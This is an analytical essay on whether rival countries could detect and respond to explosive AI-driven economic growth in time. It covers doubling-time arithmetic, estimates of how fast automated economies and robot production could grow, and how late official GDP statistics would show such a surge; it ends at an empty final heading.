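# Detection Lag and Doubling Time: Would Rivals Have Time to Respond to Explosive AI-Driven Growth?

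## What is being timed, and how much can an economy grow during a delay?

Explosive growth is growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used that threshold to ask how likely such growth is before 2100, and later writers have kept it. The case for explosive growth starts with a limit on today's economies, which can build more machines but cannot manufacture more workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do humans' cognitive work at a competitive cost, would remove that limit because it could also run robots, and factories could then produce their own workforce. Whether this will happen is disputed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the odds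 of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and cautioned against confidence in that estimate. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, acknowledges in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that most economists do not expect AGI to speed growth up much.

If such a surge (a sharp, sustained acceleration of AI-driven output) began in one country, its rivals would learn of it late and need more time to respond. Suppose the country's output doubles every year and a rival relies on figures that are twelve months old. When those figures show output at 100, actual output is already 200. If the rival takes another year to choose a response and carry it out, output will have reached 400 by the time the response takes effect, four times the level the rival planned for. At 3% annual growth, output would rise only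 from 100 to 106 over the same two years, so the age of the figures would matter little.

### Doubling time

The doubling time, T, is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For a quantity that grows by a fraction g each year, T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Growth of 3% a year means doubling in about 23 years, 30% in 2.6 years, 100% in one year, and 300% in six months. The shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage is accurate at 3% but inaccurate at high rates, giving 0.7 years instead of one at 100%. Forethought's figure for recent history, that countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, corresponds to growth of about 2.3% a year.

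The 30% threshold applies to world output, but the surge at issue here happens in one country. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive only when world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries, so an economy that fell from 100 to 60 and then grew by 50% in a year to 90 would not pass the test. A large national surge could also fail it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, by Forethought's figure. If output elsewhere grew at 3%, American output would have to rise by about 111% in a year, doubling in roughly eleven months, for world growth to reach 30% (this is illustrative arithmetic). In that case, a rival that waited for the threshold to be crossed would respond only after the American economy had more than doubled.

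### Three lags in sequence

The rival's delay has three parts. Detection lag runs from the change until the rival government has evidence it accepts, so it includes the time needed to collect a figure and the time officials take to believe it. Decision lag runs from accepted evidence to an order to act. Action lag runs from the order until the action has its effect, which might take years for a new arms factory and much less time for a cyberattack.

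The three delays add up because each starts when the previous one ends. Ministers won't order a response to a surge they don't yet believe in, and a response can't take effect before it is ordered. The sum of the three is the total lag, L. For illustration, if detection takes six months, the decision three and action three, L is twelve months. Growth over the three stages multiplies. If output doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 2 during detection, 1.41 during the decision and 1.41 during action, or 4 in total. A lost month has the same effect at any stage. It lets the rival's output grow by about another 12% if the doubling time is six months, or 26% if it is three.

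Adding up the lengths of the stages can overstate the total delay, because stages can overlap. For example, a government may draft its options while it is still weighing the evidence.

### Growth during the delay

Since L/T is the number of doublings that fit into the delay, output grows during it by a factor of

2^(L/T)

with L and T in the same units. For delays of three, twelve and twenty-four months this gives:

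| Doubling time (annual growth) | 3-month delay | 12-month delay | 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3%) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 2.6 years (30%) | 1.07 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 year (100%) | 1.19 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months (300%) | 1.41 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 months (1,500%) | 2 | 16 | 256 |

The numbers in the table are arithmetic, not forecasts. They depend only on the ratio of L to T, so halving the leader's doubling time has the same effect as doubling the rival's delay, and 4 and 16 each appear twice. Governments have been able to live with slow economic statistics because at 3% growth (the top row), even a two-year delay hides a change of only 6%. At the threshold of explosive growth, the same delay hides 70%, which is a serious error about a rival's size, though perhaps still one that a large state could absorb. With a doubling time of about one year, the leader's economy can be several times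 larger than the rival's statistics show. Binder's example matches the two-year entry in that row, where a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. He also estimates that a fully automated economy could double in one year.

A gap that opens this way does not close by itself. Forethought notes that two countries growing at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size, so an American economy eight times the size of the British one stays eight times as large. So if two rivals start level and the second begins the same surge after a delay L, the second stays behind by a factor of 2^(L/T) for as long as both keep growing at that rate. For a rival that wants to stop the surge rather than match it, the calculation instead depends on how large the surge can get before the chosen response stops working.

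The formula also assumes that T stays constant, and it may not. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Forethought's essay uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. If k is set so that the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so output has grown fourfold after eighteen months and eightfold after twenty-one. With a constant one-year doubling time, it would have grown 2.8-fold and 3.4-fold by the same dates. A late starter on the same hyperbolic path falls further behind in relative terms, because the leader is always on a faster part of the curve. The equation also gives infinite output at twenty-four months, which is impossible, so it can describe growth only until some limit takes hold.

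Even in the constant case, the largest figures in the table, 16 and especially 256, assume that no physical limit slows growth during the delay. Erdil and Besiroglu list land, energy and capital among the inputs that an economy may be unable to expand quickly enough. They also distinguish a lasting rise in the growth rate from a one-time rise in the level of output. In the second case, the formula stops applying once the rise is complete, even if the delay continues. Binder is less worried about physical limits. He notes that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so costlier minerals would slow growth little. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels altogether would, at today's costs, take closer to two years than one to double. Even on his account, then, present methods of production could not deliver a 256-fold rise over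 two years.

Individual products can reach production limits much sooner. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers, gear units used in robots, currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output. If production doubled every three months, it would reach that limit after just under five doublings, or about fifteen months. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, but that also takes time.

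### Capability, sales and physical production

So far, "output" has meant a single quantity. But at least three quantities could double in an AI surge, and they currently double at very different speeds.

AI capability is what the systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks it by the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given rate of success, measured by how long a human would need. METR (2026) reports that in its original data this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The estimates are quite uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest, and for one recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound is 2.3 times the central estimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities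 are getting harder to measure.

There is also a dispute about what the measure means. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares it with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that real work is messier and that AI systems manage much shorter tasks there. Naam writes that between June and October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, capability as measured by tests can double several times while useful work doubles once. Even if he is wrong, a model that handles tasks twice as long does not necessarily produce twice as much output.

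Sales can grow faster than either. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and reported revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter to the end of June, up from $787 million a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). That is nearly a fifteenfold rise, or a doubling about every three months (arithmetic), which puts the company in the bottom row of the table. Growth has probably slowed since. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives run-rate revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, as about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion a month later. At that rate, it would double in a little over five months. Anthropic had warned investors that its revenue growth rate could decline, according to Khaleej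 Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

The same filing is a small example of detection lag. It gave the first full view of the company's finances, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), and it came out almost four months after the end of the quarter it described. Multiplying that quarter's revenue by four gives about $46 billion a year, while the run-rate figure for the end of October is about 1.7 times as large, though the two measures are not strictly comparable. Reuters had published parts of the filing's contents beforehand, so an attentive outsider had some earlier information, but a government that insisted on confirmed accounts rather than press reports would have had to wait.

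A company's sales are a poor measure of a country's economic weight, though. Anthropic's quarterly sales, annualized, equal about 0.1% of the more than $40 trillion in value that the company attributes to knowledge workers worldwide in 2025. A firm can grow fifteenfold from a small base without visibly changing the economy, and some of its revenue is money that customers would otherwise have spent elsewhere.

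Physical production is the slowest of the three today. Epoch AI finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, though the pace varies widely by type of robot. Binder treats physical production as the better guide to military power, since armies use shells, drones and vehicles, and how many they have depends on how much a country can build rather than on the market value of that output. Dollar values can mislead, because if automated factories made ten times as many drones at a tenth of the price, the dollar value of drone production would stay the same while the arsenal grew tenfold. For that reason he declines to convert his growth estimates into GDP. American military planners who expected war with the Soviet Union also focused on productive capacity, using tables of what each industry buys from the others to study how fast industry could remobilise.

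Capability can matter militarily without any factories. Binder himself mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on one of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, because of its skill at hacking. A rival that has reason to fear cyberattack would care about capability directly. For conventional forces, however, capability matters only once it has led to production, which may happen in another country. Forethought expects that, unless Washington made a large effort to prevent it, most manufacturing after AGI would take place outside the United States even if American firms led in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere.

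A rival would also see the three at different times. Capability probably moves first, but the most advanced models are internal to companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems improving AI systems), the blogger thezvi describes a METR investigation at Anthropic which concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. He notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. The faster trend became clear only when Anthropic's internal models were included, so a foreign government that relied on released models would have missed it. Anthropic had also redacted part of the analysis.

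Sales become visible when companies report them or somebody leaks them. Physical production becomes visible last, but the factory construction that precedes it is hard to hide. Epoch AI expects that robot output cannot rise much above its current trend until new factories come online, so a surge in robots would at first be mostly construction. A rival that starts counting at the first sign of unusual capability may have years longer to respond than one that waits for the robots themselves, though its own officials could reasonably doubt such early evidence.

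## How fast could AI-driven output double?

The most detailed estimates of how fast a fully automated economy could grow put its doubling time at one to two years. They depend on the large assumption that machines can already do nearly all the work people do now. Much of the disagreement over explosive growth is about whether machines will reach that point and how long it would take.

### Why automating labour could raise the growth rate

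A workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists gains little from an eleventh lathe, and the same is true of a country that can add machines but not workers. If robots could do the machinists' work, the workshop could buy a robot with each new lathe. Doubling both lathes and robots would roughly double output, and the extra output would fund the next doubling, so growth would no longer slow as machines accumulated.

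Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap the artificial workers would have to be. In their model, an economy with no technological progress divides its investment between ordinary capital and AI workers. Using US figures, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of the computing needed to do one person's work and s is the share of output that the economy saves. They put c at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. A savings rate of 20% is then enough, and Western countries have historically saved about that much. The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. If the true figure is ten times higher, c rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so a tenfold gap would close in a little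 over eight years. The $15,000 also leaves out the robot's body, and industrial robots cost around $100,000 each.

Automated research would add to this, because a new idea raises the productivity of every machine that uses it. Erdil and Besiroglu find that, even though new ideas are getting harder to find, growth would then speed up over time if doubling both capital and AI labour raised output by at least about 60%. The model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where firms automate more as they collect data, also produces runaway growth, but only if firms accumulate capital as well.

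### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, rather than models that lump all workers into one total and all machines into another. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder combines the latest detailed US tables, which cover 402 industries in 2017, with records of the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, has 398 industries. The calculation has four steps.

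1. Binder takes from the tables what each industry needs for a unit of output, both the materials and energy it uses up and the equipment it must own.
2. He replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, which are goods that other industries in the tables can make.
3. He deducts what the industries use up in production and what they need to replace worn-out equipment.
4. He puts everything left over into new capacity, and looks for the mix of industries that can expand fastest together.

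The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find that maximum rate. Written compactly, the condition is

x = Ax + δBx + gBx

where x lists the output of each industry, A holds the inputs used per unit of output, B holds the equipment needed per unit of output, δ is the share of equipment that wears out each year and g is the growth rate. For illustration, suppose a single industry owns $100 of equipment and makes $150 of goods a year. It spends $40 on materials and energy and $10 on replacements. The remaining $100 buys a second set of equipment, so the industry doubles in about a year.

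Binder also finds that output doubles roughly every year using the 2017 tables, and tables for other advanced economies give similar results. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital. There is little reason to invest more, since nobody would be available to staff the extra factories. Robots and chips make up so little of total output in the calculation that a tenfold rise in their cost would barely affect the growth rate.

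An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Growth is roughly proportional to reinvestment, so at full reinvestment it would double in about ten months, which fits his "roughly every year". The rate also depends on how many hours a day the equipment runs, for which the technical series gives four cases, from current practice to the theoretical maximum.

Construction delays lengthen the doubling time to "well under two years", with the exact figure depending on how quickly a country builds. Epoch AI estimates that a car-style factory takes six to nine months to build in China when cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. As an illustration, an economy that would double every year if new plant started work immediately would take 16 or 17 months to double if all new plant took six to nine months to start, and two years if it took two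 years. So with the same production methods, China's output could surge noticeably faster than that of the United States, unless AI shortens Western building times.

Some of Binder's assumptions are cautious. He assumes no new technology and no savings from larger scale. He also includes costs that exist only because people work in the factories, such as the offices for managers, driver cabs and payroll systems listed in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. His main optimistic assumption is about raw materials. One reader of the series calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, though manufacturers would use less as prices rose. Binder's point about mining's small share of output holds for moderate cost increases, but it doesn't settle what would happen if an essential metal became a thousand times more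 expensive.

The yearly doubling also assumes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal, so Binder expects total output to take several years to double the first time.

### Estimates from factories, robots and animals

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reaches a similar speed by rougher methods, though they warn that they are less confident than usual. They begin by comparing what US manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its factories and machines. Citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, they give $2.6 billion of value added on $5.4 billion of capital for 2022. The unit must be trillions, but the ratio is the same either way. If the sector made nothing except copies of itself, it would take about two years to double.

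Davidson and Hadshar then expect AI to run factories better and so cut that time by a factor of two to four, from about two years to a year or less. Their calculation leaves out human labour, but they consider this a smaller problem because automated factories could run day and night.

Their other method is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and matched the best workers would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would earn that back in five months.

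Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate for two reasons. First, the $100,000 robot price includes only the rent on a factory, and a robot population that doubled every few months would need new factories. If builders normally spread a factory's cost over ten years and had to recover it in one, that part of the price would rise tenfold. Second, building factories faster costs more. They now take one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require them within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar judge that both added costs become small at a doubling time of about two years, so they move the estimate to one to two years. They then bring it back to about one, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. The estimate is imprecise: the main text gives it as about a year and the appendix as "a few years".

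Binder calculates an even shorter payback time, six weeks for a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker, but he still estimates that the economy would take about a year to double. The first robots would pay for themselves quickly because their work would sell at human wages. As robots became common, those wages would fall, and growth would depend on how fast the economy could reproduce its power stations, mines and machine tools along with the robots.

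Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the fastest doubling that technology might eventually allow. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to rebuild an economy. Fruit flies have brains and their populations can double in days, while rat populations take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper bound on how fast robots could double. Living things show that complex self-copying machines can work that fast, but nobody knows how to build a factory that does. The bound applies to technology far beyond Binder's 2017 methods, and reaching that technology would take many earlier, slower doublings.

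Some growth might not need robots. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI could direct human workers through phones and sensors. They allow for a doubling from better individual work, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs, which together would raise physical output roughly tenfold. That would be a one-time rise of just over three doublings. The tripling is based on the gap between top and average firms, and part of that gap probably reflects better equipment, which advice alone can't supply.

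### Why AI capability could grow faster than factories

An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI by doing the research themselves, could run faster than an industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more of themselves. This is partly because a developer that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies of it, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to manufacture by the million. The underlying technologies also improve at different speeds. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and that computation per dollar doubles about every two years, while robot technology takes one to four years to double.

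In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare the delays in three feedback loops. When AI improves AI software, the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. When AI designs better chips, manufacturers need many months to produce them in quantity. When robots build more chip factories, each round takes years. Davidson et al. expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data on how their staff do it.

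Short delays don't guarantee acceleration. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose hardware stays constant and research effort grows in step with the software. By simple arithmetic, each doubling of efficiency then takes about 11% less time than the one before if the figure is 1.2. If it is 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long as the one before, so growth slows. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain acceleration, and about 90% for all three loops together, before allowing for regulation or conflict.

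A software explosion would multiply what AI systems can do without directly increasing production of steel or drones. Its effect on output would depend on the work that AI still couldn't do.

### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones points out that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Jones calls tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". He accepts that growth may accelerate, but expects the large gains only after AI has automated the vast majority of those tasks.

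Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the argument. Their key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

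With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 2%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise it by only 18%. Spread over ten years, that 18% gain would add less than two percentage points to annual growth.

In the formula, everything else stays unchanged, so the people whose work AI has taken over produce nothing elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of production function but let workers and other inputs move to the remaining tasks, which raises the exponent to 1/(1 − σ). The difference is large, as shown in the table, which gives the factor by which output rises, calculated from each formula.

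| Share of tasks that still need people | σ = 0.3, inputs stay put | σ = 0.3, inputs move | σ = 0.5, inputs stay put | σ = 0.5, inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| One-quarter | 1.8 | 7.2 | 4 | 16 |
| One in 20 | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

Binder argues that if humans must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The second formula gives the same result when tasks can't substitute for each other at all, so his reply holds even under the strictest weak-link assumption, provided that displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Whether accountants could become electricians or nurses, and how quickly, matters more here than the exact value of σ. The largest numbers in the table also assume unlimited machine work on the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI added only nine times the existing input,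 output could rise tenfold at most.

These factors are one-time gains, so the doubling time depends on how long the transition takes. A 72-fold rise is about six doublings. If it takes ten years, output doubles every 19 months on average, and if it takes 40 years, every six and a half years. Erdil and Besiroglu regard 30 to 40 years as the slowest plausible transition. They also expect growth to come late in the transition, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

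The same formula covers other objections. Customers may insist on human teachers or therapists, and companies may keep people in charge of AI systems they don't trust. Either would raise the share of tasks left to people. With a quarter of tasks left and σ at one-third, Erdil and Besiroglu get an eightfold rise in output, which exceeds 30% a year only if it takes less than about eight years. They think both assumptions are pessimistic, and cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States. Those estimates, like Jones and Tonetti's evidence, are based on past technology.

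Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with automation and research speeding each other up. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, annual growth reaches 2.5% by 2075. If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 6.1% by 2030 and 9.6% by 2040, and output becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even at 9.6%, output would take seven and a half years to double. That scenario starts from growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so the economy isn't yet on that path. The numbers are preliminary. For one step, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", they asked ChatGPT which tasks industry had automated in each year.

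In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that new ideas in this model improve all tasks at once, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no AI workers that a country can accumulate and no AI that improves itself. Coey admits that these changes are much easier to suggest than to model. In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones allows.

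Physical work may be the weak link that lasts longest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a numerical example in which AI automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The example assumes that physical work needs vastly more computation and that the world's computing capacity grows by about 22% a year. If capacity doubled every year instead, simple arithmetic shortens the 92 years to about 27. The example therefore supports a gap between cognitive and physical automation more firmly than any particular date.

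### Regulation, resources and slow adoption

Governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from certain jobs or use copyright law to cut off training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such measures are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a government that didn't go along would gain enormously. They point to Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans as futile. Binder adds that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. These arguments give better reason to think a worldwide ban would fail than to think rules wouldn't slow a particular country for several years.

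The limits set by land and energy are further off. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people could build on about a hundred times more land than they do now, and that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. Output would take almost 18 years to rise a hundredfold at 30% growth a year, and less than seven if it doubled every year. Resource limits therefore leave room for a surge that would be very large for a rival, even if it could not last long. Erdil and Besiroglu are less sure about unidentified obstacles. Based on past accelerations, they estimate a 40% chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth speeds up tenfold, though they lower this considerably after looking at specific candidates.

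Businesses also take time to adopt new technology. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, traces many of the productivity gains of the 1990s to investments in the 1970s and 1980s. Binder argues that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion, and that a delay of a few years matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more quickly than cars or railways did, since hiring one is more like hiring a skilled employee than installing new equipment.

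### Economists who expect small gains

The White House chapter lists estimates of how much AI will raise the level of GDP over ten years: 0.9% to 1.6% from the economist Daron Acemoglu, 7% from Goldman Sachs, and 20% to 45% from Aldasoro and colleagues. Even a 45% gain would add only about 3.8 percentage points a year to growth, so none of these estimates comes close to explosive growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Jones's essay, while accepting that AI capabilities will keep growing very fast.

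Most of these forecasts assume that AI replaces only part of human work, so they don't address Binder's question. The White House chapter also includes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate for AI that can do every human task, which is growth of 45% a year, a doubling in under two years. Binder criticises Acemoglu for assuming that AI's abilities stay at their 2023 level for ten years. The White House also objects to the lowest estimates on the grounds that AI investment alone added 1.3% to GDP, annualised, in the first half of 2025. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Acemoglu estimated what companies would gain from using AI, while the 1.3% measures spending on building it.

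### What is growing now

Revenue at AI companies is growing fastest. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was doubling in a little over five months in October 2026, and the White House reports that revenue at top AI companies has been tripling each year, or doubling about every seven and a half months. But a sector that is 0.5% of an economy and doubles in a year adds at most half a percentage point to growth.

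Robot production varies much more. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 are:

| Type of robot | Units made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |

Humanoids and quadrupeds already double faster than Binder's automated economy would, but from very small bases. At Forethought's production cost of $30,000 to $150,000 each, the humanoids made in 2025 cost between $0.5 billion and $2.4 billion in total. Epoch AI considers their growth anomalous because most buyers want them for research or marketing rather than productive work. Robotic arms, which do the most factory work today, are growing slowest.

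Wartime production shows how quickly output of a single product can grow when a government makes it a priority. American tank output grew almost 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War, and fighter output 2.8-fold. Epoch AI concludes that a comparable surge in demand could cut the doubling time for robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots to between 10 and 16 months. But the United States built its tanks partly by converting car factories, and an economy can't expand every industry by taking capacity from the others.

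GDP has not grown at a comparable pace. The White House gives average real growth of 2.5% a year between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025 for members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, and 1.1% for the G7 countries. At those rates, output doubles in about 28 and 63 years. The White House links the difference to the partners' approach to AI, but the partners, which range from Japan to Qatar, also differ from the G7 in many other ways. Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, reflects a new technology only after businesses have reorganised around it, so the White House treats it as a late indicator.

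Doubling the whole economy in one year would require growth at 40 times the Pax Silica rate. The nearest modern precedent Erdil and Besiroglu give is China's catch-up growth, which ran at around 10% a year for long periods and peaked at about 15%. Even at the peak rate, an economy would take five years to double, and China reached that rate by adopting methods that richer countries had already developed.

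## How late would official statistics show a surge?

The United States publishes its first estimate of GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends, which is two and a half months after the middle of that quarter. The next quarter's estimate comes out three months later. If output doubled every six months, it would have grown by about a third between the middle of the first quarter and the first estimate, and by almost 90% by the time of the second (illustrative arithmetic). This is the best case, because it assumes that a rival reads the estimate on the day it is published and believes it.

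### From the factory to a published figure

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that compiles GDP, uses surveys, tax records and other business data that arrive at different times. A factory that shipped robots in August 2026 might report its shipments in a monthly survey within weeks, but its annual survey and tax return would come much later. BEA therefore estimates each quarter's output several times. The table gives the dates of the estimates for July to September 2026, the first three of which come from BEA's *Release Schedule*.

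| Estimate | Date | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | 29 October 2026 | Early survey results, and projections where data are missing |
| Second | 25 November 2026 | Fuller surveys, first figures on incomes |
| Third | 23 December 2026 | Fuller surveys again, with detail by industry and state |
| Annual update | Each September | Annual surveys and tax records |
| Comprehensive update | About every five years | Economic census, new definitions and methods |

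Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024) explain in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* that the projections in the early estimates follow past trends. These projections work well when an industry changes slowly but would be too low for one that had just begun to accelerate.

The better sources are years old when they arrive. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the September 2026 update drew on business survey data and tax returns for 2023. The survey was new, and its details had come too late for the previous year's update, so the usual wait is probably about a year shorter. The government's census of businesses, taken every five years, is slower still. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2022 Economic Census Release Schedule* lists the first broad results for January 2024 and the detailed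 results after that. BEA (2023) scheduled a September 2023 release for the 2017 input-output tables that Binder used. By then, an economy that had doubled every year since the end of 2017 would have been more than fifty times larger.

### How much the figures change

All US growth figures here are annual rates, the growth over a year if the quarter's pace continued. For the last quarter of 2025, BEA (2026) first estimated 1.4%, and its third estimate was 0.5%. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) now shows 0.2%. The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 fell from 2.0% to 1.6% (Quartz, 2026), then rose to 2.1% in BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate for the third quarter of 2026 from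 3.4% to 4.3% within four weeks.

These changes are a little larger than usual. BEA (2026) finds that growth estimates moved by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the first and third estimates from 2000 to 2024, and by less in recent years. Fixler and colleagues find that, between 1999 and 2022, the first estimates differed by an average of 1.21 points from the latest ones, which include the annual and five-yearly updates. The third estimates differed by 1.19 points, so a rival that waited two more months for them would gain almost no accuracy.

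Revisions are much larger for the spending that would come first in a surge. Estimates of growth in business structures, such as factories, changed by an average of 8.3 percentage points, up or down, between the first estimate and the latest, and the first estimate was on average 3 points too low. A rival watching for an early wave of factory construction would be using one of the least reliable figures in the national accounts.

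China's National Bureau of Statistics normally releases quarterly GDP within three weeks of the quarter's end, sooner than BEA's 30-day estimate, which BEA describes as the world's timeliest. The Chinese bureau verifies each annual total about a year later, and economic censuses can then change the level of GDP. The census for 2004 raised it by 16.8%, and those for 2018 and 2023 raised it by 2.1% and 2.7%.

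China's headline rate also responds more slowly to an acceleration, because it compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. If an economy that had been growing at 5% a year suddenly began to double every year, then after one quarter the American method would give a growth rate of 100% and the Chinese headline would give 23%. Even 23% would be hard to overlook, and the Chinese bureau also publishes quarter-on-quarter rates, so the difference in method would matter more for a milder surge.

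### The 2025 shutdown

These schedules depend on the agencies being open. BEA had planned to publish its first estimate for July to September 2025 on 30 October, but cancelled it because of a 43-day government shutdown, according to Stocktwits' *BEA Cancels Q3 2025 GDP Advance Estimate Due To 43-Day Federal Shutdown*. BEA (2025) moved the release to 23 December, 84 days after the quarter's end, and cut the usual three estimates to two. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) put growth at 4.3%. On 22 December, the newest figure still covered April to June, a quarter whose midpoint was more than seven months in the past. An economy that doubled every six months would have grown 2.3-fold in that time.

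The delay also pushed the next quarter's first estimate from 29 January to 20 February 2026. Some price data for October 2025 were missing, so BEA (2026) used the average of September and November. This is harmless when prices rise by a few tenths of a percent a month, but less safe when they are collapsing.

The U.S. Census Bureau also suspended its early monthly indicator reports for September, October and November 2025, according to its *Advance Economic Indicators Press Release Schedule*. A rival that planned to use monthly data when GDP was late would have had neither on time.

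### Faster series

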